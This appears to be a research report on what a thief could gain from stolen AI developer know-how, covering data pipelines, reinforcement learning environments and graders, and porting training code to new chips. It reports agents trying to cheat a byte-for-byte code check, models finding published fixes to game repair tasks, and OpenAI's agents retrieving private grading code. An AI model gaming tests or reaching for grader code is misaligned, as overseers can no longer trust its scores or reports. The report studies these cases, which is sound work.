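Developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents to rebuild a 2009 Call of Duty game in three months, using more than 500 billion tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. After the first month, the agents' code ran but did the wrong things. Heumann then added a check that compared the rebuilt code with the original byte for byte. The agents tried to cheat the check at first. The rebuilt game now has 99% of the original's functions, and 83% of them match exactly. Heumann estimated the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 by another calculation.

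Companies that modernise old business software can use a similar check, running the old and new versions on the same data and comparing the results. TechSpot cites banks' overnight jobs as an example. It also reports that a blog post about COBOL, the language of many old banking systems, sent IBM's share price down sharply earlier in 2026. The fall is evidence of what investors expected, but not of how many systems had been moved.

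MirrorCode provides better evidence on translating code between programming languages. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400, without seeing its source code. A thief who has the source code should find translation easier, as long as he can check the result.

### Why a training run is harder to check

An exact automatic check makes up for a lot of unreliability, because an agent can keep trying until an attempt passes. If an agent gets a function right only once in 20 attempts, it will need 20 attempts on average, and at ten seconds per check, the checking will take a little over three minutes. Without the check, the agent would have no way to tell which version of the function is right.

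GPT-6 Astra had a milder version of this problem in Spence's experiment. It solved 88% of the test programs on a single attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. But identifying a correct attempt among the four required the researchers' private grader.

Rewrites of some parts of a training codebase are easy to check. A kernel rewritten for a new chip should give the same numbers as the original, apart from rounding, and agents already write kernels using such tests. A rewritten data pipeline should keep the same documents, and a rewritten evaluation harness should give the same scores to the same answers. A thief who can run the stolen code, or who has its saved outputs, can therefore have agents rewrite these parts one at a time and compare each with the original.

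The training run as a whole offers no such check. One stage of Apertus training took 463 hours, long enough for an agent with a ten-second check to test more than 166,000 versions of a function. Even when the run is over, the thief has no better model to compare his own with. Luck can also make a run look better than it is, as in Owen and Bye's experiment.

Stolen experiment logs would help a thief catch many mistakes early. If the logs show how the developer's loss fell during training, he can compare the first few hundred steps with those of his own run and stop if the two differ by more than rounding and chance would explain. This check would miss problems that appear later, like the collapse in the VeXact experiment.

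Logs, test suites and saved outputs should therefore become more useful to a thief as agents improve, because they let the agents work longer without an expert watching. They are worth protecting even if they contain no new technique.

### Two opposed effects on the value of stolen code

AI lowers the cost of adapting stolen code and also the cost of writing the same code anew. The time a thief saves is the difference between the two, so it can shrink even while theft gets easier. Some invented numbers show how:

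| Who has the stolen code | Months to write their own | Months to adapt the stolen code | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced company, without AI | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Experienced company, with AI | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Inexperienced team, without AI | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Inexperienced team, with AI | 20 | 4 | 16 |

AI cuts the time the experienced company needs to adapt the stolen code from ten months to one, but the theft now saves it five months instead of 14. Further progress in adapting code can't reverse this, because AI can remove at most the ten months that the job originally took. Once AI has removed more than ten months from writing the software anew, the theft saves less time than it did before. Five months could still be worth more than 14 once were if the whole field is moving faster.

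The inexperienced team gets the opposite result. Without AI, it would have gained nothing from the theft, because making sense of the stolen code would have taken as long as writing its own. With AI, it saves 16 months. It would still need the chips for a large training run, so the main beneficiaries would be organisations with plenty of computing power but few experienced engineers.

AI has probably reduced the work of rewriting software most for products that anyone can run, because developers can compare their version with the original as often as they like. Koebler reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's programs and Microsoft Office appeared within a few days of each other, and that people also used AI to rewrite Anthropic's Claude Code after its source leaked.

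A competitor can't compare its work with an AI developer's training software, because outsiders have no copy to run. It can use public frameworks and papers as a guide, but it has to find its own mistakes, some of which appear only in long training runs. MirrorCode's results therefore probably overstate how easily a competitor could replace such software without theft. They are a better guide to what a thief could do, who would have the original to compare with.

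## Published records of pretraining data pipelines

Developers differ a lot in how much they disclose about preparing pretraining data. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, lists the modules of the model's data pipeline (deduplication, filtering, topic labelling, text extraction) without giving their thresholds. A few other developers publish their pipelines in detail. Most developers start from much the same web pages, so these detailed records are the best guide to what a closed pipeline must contain.

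Two projects did a lot to establish the usual method of changing one step of the pipeline, training a small model on the resulting data, and testing the model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports training more than 70 trial models to build a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments on text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens.

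### The steps and what each one is worth

The newest detailed record is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the company Reflection AI published with its first open-weight model. Leaving aside pages in other languages, more than 90% of Beam's web text disappeared along the way:

| After this step | Trillions of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extracting text, removing exact copies, sorting by subject | 111.0 |
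| Removing near-copies | 52.7 |
| Applying simple rules | 19.5 |
| Applying quality classifiers | 9.7 |

The usual source of pretraining text is Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. It offers text already extracted from web pages, but that text retains a lot of menus and other clutter. Li and colleagues compared models by their average score on 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on Common Crawl's extracted text scored 20.7, while models trained on text extracted with the program trafilatura scored 24.5. Reflection AI uses its own proprietary extraction program because public ones often lose mathematics and code.

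Simple rules then discard pages that are in the wrong language, too short or too repetitive. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, such rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The standard rules can also discard good text. When Reflection AI tried them on the technical web text it had decided to keep, they removed 80–88% of it, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. The company therefore sorts pages into mathematics, code, science and general text early on and filters each group with different rules.

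Deduplication removes copies of text, but removing more copies isn't always better. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, starting from the newest, and their trial models hardly improved. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots. They got much better results by deduplicating each snapshot separately. The Olmo 3 team removes copies across its whole collection but later repeats the best text up to seven times. Someone who copied the Olmo 3 team's deduplication but not its repetition might get the same poor result that Penedo's team first got.

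Next, a classifier scores the remaining pages for quality. In DataComp-LM, a simple classifier raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 27.5 to 30.2, and did better than asking a language model whether each page was useful. The choice of good examples to train the classifier on mattered even more. In tests on a larger model, using Wikipedia pages as the examples gave 35.7, while a mixture of instruction-style answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" gave 41.0.

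For FineWeb, a language model rated 460,000 pages for educational value, and the team trained a small classifier on most of these ratings. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Training on the kept text raised accuracy from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Reflection AI reports that training took about 35% more compute to reach the same loss on general web text with the DataComp-LM classifier than with its own. A classifier can also help by keeping more good text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), adding model-based filters to simple rules doubled the amount of text kept, with similar performance.

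Developers increasingly add synthetic text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had a language model rewrite fairly good web pages with five different prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. But when the Olmo 3 team tested NVIDIA's earlier synthetic data, four of the five types did worse than ordinary web pages, so the team kept only the question-and-answer pairs. In a different comparison of the same data, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reported a score of 61.3 for real pages plus the question-and-answer pairs and 60.6 for synthetic text alone.

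The developer then has to decide how much of each source to use. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3:

1. Train many tiny models, each on a different mix.
2. Fit a formula that predicts performance on each task from the proportions in the mix.
3. Solve for the mix with the best predicted average, with a limit on how often any source may repeat.

In a test with billion-parameter models, the best mix needed about a third as many training steps as a mix that kept each source at its natural share. The final Olmo 3 pretraining mix was 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% code and 2.6% mathematical web pages, with small amounts of scientific papers and Wikipedia.

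The mix also changes during training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a switch from a mix that favours variety to one that favours quality after about 15 trillion of 20 trillion tokens. The share of general web text fell from about 49% to 38%. Many developers add a shorter stage called midtraining, with more specialised data. For Olmo 3's midtraining, the team considered 25 sources of mathematical text, tested them in 80 short training runs, and kept five.

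### What 80,000 chip-hours of trials leave behind

All these trials can end in very small files. Penedo and colleagues developed three of FineWeb's filters as follows:

1. They measured more than 50 properties, such as average line length, in a better and a worse set of web pages.
2. They looked for properties that differed between the two sets, and chose 16 thresholds.
3. They tested the 16 filters by training models with 1.7 billion parameters, and kept the three that helped most.

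The pipeline discards a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together, these filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

The FineWeb trials took about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips in total, but a description of the resulting pipeline would fit on a page. It would name the extraction program and a few filters from older datasets, and give the three new thresholds, the deduplication settings and the education classifier's cut-off of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The classifier also takes up little space, because the team trained only a linear formula on top of a public model.

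A thief could record the result of the DataComp-LM classifier tests even more briefly, in a single sentence. Li and colleagues compared four sets of good examples and three thresholds in six runs of about 3,700 chip-hours each, or about 22,200 in total. They found that a developer should use the forum posts and instruction-style answers as the good examples and keep the top 10% of pages.

Someone who has the prompt used to create a dataset can make a substitute for it. The Olmo 3 team wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematical web pages, but its licence was too restrictive. The team ran the SwallowMath prompt on similar pages with a different language model and produced 5.6 billion tokens. In short tests, the new version raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. A thief who copied a developer's prompts could do the same without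 copying any of the developer's text.

But the chip-hours spent developing a file are a poor measure of how much time it saves. A company with 1,000 chips could repeat all the FineWeb trials in 3.3 days of computing. The researchers' time probably matters more, because they need the results of one step before they can test the next.

Finding the mixing proportions can take even less compute. The Olmo 3 team's rule of thumb is to train five models per source or topic, so 24 web topics need 120 models with 30 million parameters each. Training them would take about 85 chip-hours if they used chips as efficiently as the smallest models in DataComp-LM. The real figure is probably higher, but a company that already has the data and a good set of tests could work out its own proportions quickly.

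The trials behind a frontier model probably cost much more. Reflection AI tested changes on a series of models with up to about 6 billion active parameters and accepted only those that helped reliably across sizes.

### Is a data pipeline the easiest know-how to steal?

Pretraining data pipeline code is certainly among the easiest code to copy and read. Its thresholds also work on any chip, unlike a kernel, but a thief still needs the text to apply them to.

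Some of that text is public, but the datasets are very large. The DataComp-LM pool takes up 370 terabytes when compressed, and the Olmo 3 web text is still 36.5 terabytes after deduplication. A thief could legally download Common Crawl and run the stolen pipeline on it, but this takes compute. Applying FineWeb's education classifier took 6,000 chip-hours. Other text isn't public. Reflection AI bought or obtained web pages from third-party providers and used licensed textbooks in midtraining, and the thief would have to find substitutes for these.

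Settings that work on one collection of text may not work on another. For example, a filter based on how many lines end in punctuation depends on where the extraction program puts line breaks. *SampleMix* (2025) warns that its mixing settings may not transfer to other datasets. In DataComp-LM, adding books, Wikipedia, code and similar sources raised a weaker web dataset's score by 2.2 points but lowered the best one's by 1.2. Someone who copied the proportions from one pipeline and the filters from another could therefore end up with a worse model.

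The thief would also inherit any faults in the classifiers. After it began training Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA found that its classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements. A thief would have found no sign of this in the classifier files.

### Do the settings suit a different model size?

Reflection AI sorted English web pages into 20 quality levels and tested how many to keep. The smallest trial models did best with the top three levels, and the largest with the top six. For Beam, which was much larger, the team chose the top nine. A thief would see that number in the configuration but might not realise it was partly a guess.

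The best proportions of data may also change with model size and the amount of data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models do best with more general knowledge and less mathematics and code. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that the order of importance of some sources reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold.

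Other experiments found that choices transfer well:

- Li and colleagues ranked ten ways of preparing data and got similar rankings with models of 400 million and 7 billion parameters.
- *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports almost the same ranking of mixes at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters.
- In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mix chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned mix on a 16-billion-parameter model.
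- *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in the best filtering threshold as compute increased.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the better of two mixes can stay better at every size even if the ideal mix changes. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) found that the best proportions depend on scale, but that a formula fitted to small runs can predict them. A thief who wants a model of about the same size could probably copy the developer's table of proportions and do well. For a much larger model, such a formula or the results of the developer's trials at several sizes would be more useful to him than the table.

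With enough compute, filters may stop helping. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of various sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the data many times. Small models did better with most of the filters, but sufficiently large models did best on the unfiltered text after enough training. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the usual approximation (six times the active parameters times the tokens), which is about 300,000 times less, so stolen filters won't become worthless for this reason any time soon.

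### How much a closed pipeline adds to the public ones

Reflection AI's comparison with the DataComp-LM classifier gives a rough idea of how much better a closed pipeline can be than a public one. Beam's pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. If the 35% figure from that comparison applied to the whole run, using the public classifier would have added up to ten days, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. The real difference would be smaller, because English web text made up only 35% of the training mix.

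Even a fraction of 1.4 million chip-hours could be more than all the FineWeb trials used, and the company saves that compute again each time it trains a model. But a rival with spare chips could get the same result by training for longer.

Public pipelines are also good enough for many developers to build on. *Olmo 3* reports using public collections for its code and mathematical web pages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that drew more than a quarter of its training mix from NVIDIA's public web and code datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using NVIDIA's synthetic question-and-answer data. Anyone who releases a model trained on that data must follow the licences of the Qwen and DeepSeek models that generated it.

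A thief would therefore gain little from the parts of a pipeline that resemble FineWeb or Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 dataset. He would gain more from parts with no good public equivalent, such as Reflection AI's extraction program or the results of trials on models larger than academic researchers can afford to train.

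## Market and incident evidence on reinforcement learning environments and graders

Public datasets can replace much of a pretraining pipeline, but the tasks and graders that developers use in reinforcement learning have fewer good substitutes. Developers buy many of these from specialist companies, so they have market prices, unlike most internal code.

### A software repair task from start to finish

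Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. One typical task is to fix a bug in a program. Suppose a calendar program crashes when someone adds a year to 29 February. The task could work like this:

1. The environment starts a sealed-off copy of the program as it was just before its real programmers fixed the bug.
2. The model gets a short description of the crash. It can open files, edit them and run the program.
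3. When the model finishes, the grader adds two tests that the model hasn't seen. Adding one year must give 28 February, and adding four years must give 29 February.
4. The grader also runs the program's 300 older tests, in case the repair broke something else.
5. If all 302 tests pass, the attempt earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.

The code for such a task can be short, but somebody has to check that the task is fair. A model could reasonably decide that a year after 29 February is 1 March. If the grader expects a different date and the description doesn't give it, the grader will reject a good repair. Even well-known collections have faults like this. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of repair tasks, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks in a spot check had substantial problems.

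The task also has to be the right difficulty. The DAPO team found that a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same reward. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a batch of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including a success, and a batch of 64 has a 73% chance. A task can therefore be too hard for one developer but useful to another that can run more attempts.

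Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no attempt fully succeeds. Surge AI, which sells environments, describes graders that score each criterion separately, so that a developer can reward an attempt that meets eight out of ten. But partial credit is easy to get wrong. In the calendar example, the 300 older tests pass before the model does anything, so a grader that gave equal credit for each test would give a score of 99% to a model that changed nothing.

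Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said resistance to cheating matters most. A model might look up a published solution or find the real fix in the program's later version history. One founder said checking for such tricks takes "many many iterations". Someone who copied the finished environment would get the defences without discovering for themselves how models cheat.

### Criteria for work that has no tests

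No automatic test can show whether a financial analysis is good, so developers pay professionals to write down what a good one contains. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026) describes one such project at Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. A thief could read these lists and use them straight away.

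*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) says that Mercor had 256 professionals build imaginary companies, complete with files and working software, for one set of tests. The professionals averaged nearly 13 years of experience. If each spent five to ten days on the work, as Dagher's account suggests, the set would have taken one person five to ten years to build.

Engineers then have to make the simulated software work. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it succeeded, and a PDF reader that garbled tables. Fixing such faults and improving how the model used its tools raised the average reward of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor also found that its model struggled to learn some tasks because the grader was bad at extracting changes from files,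 but could learn them once engineers replaced the file-comparison program. A thief who copied the repaired code would get these fixes.

### What developers pay

The website price below comes from SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which says that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of sites. The other prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
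| One task | usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | often six or seven figures per quarter |

Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Figures for 2026 cover a broader range of training data. Handshake, another vendor, estimates that several leading AI companies spend close to $1 billion a year on data made by people (黄, 2026, *本周AI项目推荐*). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models, according to a financial document cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, so most of what its customers pay is for professionals'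 time.

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Dagher takes this as a sign of how big an advantage exclusive data gives. A developer that pays $5 million for tasks it could have shared for $1 million must put a high value on keeping them from its rivals. But part of the extra $4 million may also pay for tasks that suit the buyer's model better.

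A high price doesn't guarantee good data. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the final price was only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was carefully made and the rest was padding. Chinese developers have started testing each vendor's data in training experiments and blacklisting bad suppliers. The test results would be worth stealing too, because without them a thief wouldn't know which parts of a developer's collection to use.

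### Environments that anyone can download

Prime Intellect launched its Environments Hub in August 2025 to make reinforcement learning more accessible outside the leading companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025). Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research tasks such as the NanoGPT speedrun.

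A thief would gain little from a developer's ordinary programming tasks, because a lot of programming material is already free. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* offers 258,000 recorded attempts, including 103,000 failures, at 51,000 tasks. Buying that many tasks from a vendor at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $10 million to $102 million, although tasks sold individually are presumably better.

Less free material is available for office work. Mercor has published its training script and 480 test tasks, but it sells the 1,928 tasks it used to train its models. It evidently expects to earn more from the tasks than from the code. Mercor also argues that the data mattered more than the algorithm, because the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. This comparison understates the algorithm's contribution, because the changes improved a method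 that already worked, and the tasks would have added nothing without a training method.

### The Mercor breach and OpenAI's grading code

Attackers breached Mercor in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the company confirmed the breach and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The attackers got contractors' personal information, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), which reports at least seven class-action lawsuits. Huxiu puts the total amount of data stolen at four terabytes.

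It is less clear whether the attackers also got the developers' training material. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor had not confirmed the full scope of the breach when TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* appeared. The screenshots alone could reveal tasks and grading criteria, because the people who write these have them open on their screens.

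Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and the pause was still in place in July. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. According to Claw Times, OpenAI said the breach didn't affect its users' data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated, but the company didn't comment publicly at the time.

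Mercor kept growing, with revenue up 70% in the first half of the year, and later raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Its other customers may have thought the damage was small, or may have had no good replacement. None of these reports links a competitor's model to the stolen files, so the breach is better evidence of how seriously developers take such a loss than of what a thief can do with the material.

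In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents retrieved private grading code from the company, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). METR's August 2026 investigation of the wider incident found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Once a model has seen a grader's code, the model's developer can't be sure that a high score means good work. A leaked grader can therefore lose value for its owner even if no competitor gets it.

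### How well environments work for a new owner

Vendors often deliver an environment as a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes it as software that a developer can plug a model into. This makes environments easier to reuse than kernels or learning rates, and they may be the most portable form of post-training know-how.

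Vendors' experiments support this. Training on Mercor's 1,928 tasks raised a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on separate test tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%, and a smaller model gained about as many percentage points. Most of the improvement remained when the models worked with a very different set of tools. Surge AI trained another Qwen model on office tasks and found that it also improved at programming. But both companies sell environments and chose which results to publish.

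Graders are less portable if they depend on another model. Mercor's training setup uses a language model as a judge, and a thief who had to use a different judge might get different scores.

Tasks also go out of date as models improve. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, an expert who wrote linguistics tasks for OpenAI told Palazzolo that he used to find three or four a week that the o3 model couldn't do, but that this became harder with GPT-5. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a developer might drop a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time.

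This matters less to a thief whose model is weaker than the developer's. Tasks the developer has dropped might be ideal for training that model, while the newest ones might be impossible for it. The simulated software also stays useful longer than the tasks, since one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of them and the thief can write harder ones.

Many outsiders can buy environments. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes described standard datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that founders of two rival companies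 have criticised Mercor's Chinese sales, but Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge AI contributed a lot to two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, companies can benefit a lot from environments they didn't build, although a thief, unlike a paying customer, can't ask the vendor for help.

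When an environment is on general sale, stealing it saves a thief little more than the price and the wait for delivery. A thief gains more when the environment is exclusive or was built in-house. Some developers build their own partly to keep their training priorities secret. Dagher wants the US government to ban sales to listed Chinese developers. A ban would make stolen environments more valuable to those developers by removing the legal alternative.

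Even then, a stolen collection would include only the tasks that existed at the time of the theft. Dagher describes how developers find out what their model still can't do and order more tasks to fill the gaps. He argues that years of this work have concentrated know-how in a few vendors, and a thief who copied one delivery would not gain their ability to produce new tasks.

Running the tasks also takes a lot of compute. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Mechanize, another environment company. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize starts with attempts of around 100,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $1.50 each. It expects the cost per task to rise about fivefold within a year. At five times $1.50 per attempt, $2,400 would pay for about 320 attempts.

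At that rate, training on 1,928 tasks would cost $4.6 million in compute, and buying them at the usual prices would add between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Stealing the tasks would therefore save between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. Mechanize's estimate may be too high for many thieves, because it concerns frontier training and the company has an interest in making expensive tasks look like good value. Mercor's run used only 16 attempts per task in each pass through the set.

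A thief with little compute could also skip reinforcement learning and train a model to imitate successful attempts at the environment's tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. The thief could generate the attempts by running a capable model in the stolen environment, or steal the developer's recordings of successful attempts. Developers therefore have reason to guard those recordings as closely as the environments.

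## Engineering records of moving training code to other hardware

A stolen reinforcement learning environment runs on most computers. Training code is less portable, because its programmers tune it to the chips and network of a particular cluster. It may run at a fraction of its original speed on other chips, or not run at all.

### Why fast code is tied to its chips

Chips can multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from main memory. Fast code therefore divides the work into blocks that fit in the small memories beside the arithmetic units. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper about an AI system that writes kernels, explains that these memories differ so much among Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's own chips that programmers can't move kernels directly from one to another. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one platform, and a new generation of chips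 makes the tuning obsolete every 12 to 18 months.

Other differences between chips matter too:

- **Number formats.** The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that Nvidia chips older than the Hopper generation get no speedup from the 8-bit version of one popular kernel.
- **Compilers.** Programmers write for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, for AMD's in HIP and for Huawei's in AscendC. These languages organise the work differently, so a line-by-line translation is usually slow. Triton code can run on several makers' chips, but often not at full speed.
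- **Communication libraries.** These programs move data between chips. DeepSeek's kernels for this job rely on an undocumented behaviour of Nvidia's chips.
- **Links between chips.** Slow links leave the arithmetic units waiting for data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a formula for when a chip can hide the traffic between the model's sub-networks behind computation. For the larger V4 model, the chip may do at most 6,144 operations for each byte its links can carry. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second therefore needs links of at least 163 gigabytes a second.

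### Attention, from formula to kernel

Attention is the step in which a language model works out how much each token should draw on the others. For a text of *N* tokens, the model computes three tables, *Q*, *K* and *V*, each with *N* rows and *d* columns. The output is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*.

*QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so the resulting weights in each row add up to 1. Multiplying by *V* then gives each token a weighted average of the rows of *V*.

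A simple program would write the whole table of scores to main memory. For 32,768 tokens, that table has about a billion entries and takes 2.1 gigabytes, and a model computes many such tables. A family of kernels called FlashAttention works through the table in blocks instead. It keeps running totals for each row and rescales them when a later block contains a larger score, so it never stores the full table.

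This method works on any chip, but its best implementation works only on some. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) tunes the method for Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. Each of the B200's 148 processors has a 256-kilobyte memory for the results of matrix multiplication, which Hopper chips lack. A block of 128 by 128 numbers takes 64 kilobytes at four bytes each, so two blocks of scores and two of outputs fill this memory exactly.

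Blackwell also doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up exponentials. One block with *d* = 128 needs 4 × 128³ operations for multiplication and 128² exponentials, which take this many clock cycles:

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |

On Hopper, a kernel can do the exponentials while it waits for the multiplications. On Blackwell both take equally long, so Zadouri's team moved some of the exponentials to other arithmetic units. These units split the exponent into a whole number *n* and a fraction *f*, approximate 2^*f* by 1 + 0.6951*f* + 0.2276*f*² + 0.0771*f*³, and multiply the result by 2^*n*. For 2^3.5, this gives 8 × 1.4141 = 11.313, while the correct value to three decimals is 11.314.

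The resulting kernel reaches up to 71% of the B200's theoretical speed and is up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. A Hopper kernel might not run on the B200 at all, because Blackwell dropped Hopper's matrix instructions. Code also needed rewriting to run efficiently on Hopper, the previous generation. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's theoretical speed, while the rewrite reached 75%.

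A thief would gain little from a secret kernel for ordinary attention, because the public ones are so good. The blog post *FlashAttention-4* reports that Nvidia's own library now performs about as well as the FlashAttention-4 kernel. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further gain of 7.3% on average. If a developer used an unpublished form of attention, its kernels would have no such public substitute.

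### What a slow port costs

Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the calculations a model requires. If a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and completes 400 trillion useful ones, its utilisation is 40%.

Suppose stolen code runs at 40% of the theoretical speed of its original chips, but at only 15% after a crude port to other chips with the same theoretical speed. The same training run would then need about 2.7 times as much chip time, so a 30-day run would take 80 days on the same number of chips. If the new chips also had half the theoretical speed, it would take 160 days.

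Delaying the run to tune the code may save time overall. If three weeks of tuning raised utilisation from 15% to 30%, the run would take 40 days and the whole project would take 61, which is 19 days less than if the run started at once.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reports a similar case in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), in which its engineers further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. An open-source recipe reached 11.67% utilisation, and their tuned version reached 34.22%, making it 2.93 times as fast. The recipe already ran on Ascend, so code written for Nvidia's chips might have started at even lower utilisation.

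Some of the gain came from dividing the model differently. Each Ascend chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, and a simple division splits each layer across four chips, which must then constantly exchange results. The engineers split the attention layers across only two chips. They also rejected DualPipeV, a schedule related to one that DeepSeek uses, because it needs more memory and mainly hides the delay from a type of traffic that took only 14.5% of their communication time. A thief who kept DeepSeek's schedule would have used scarce memory to address a minor problem.

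The kernels also needed changes. A Triton kernel for one simple operation gave correct results but split the work into 4,096 pieces. A version rewritten in AscendC split it into 48 and ran 7.5 times as fast.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek's attempt to change hardware went badly at first. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports that the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running the finished model).

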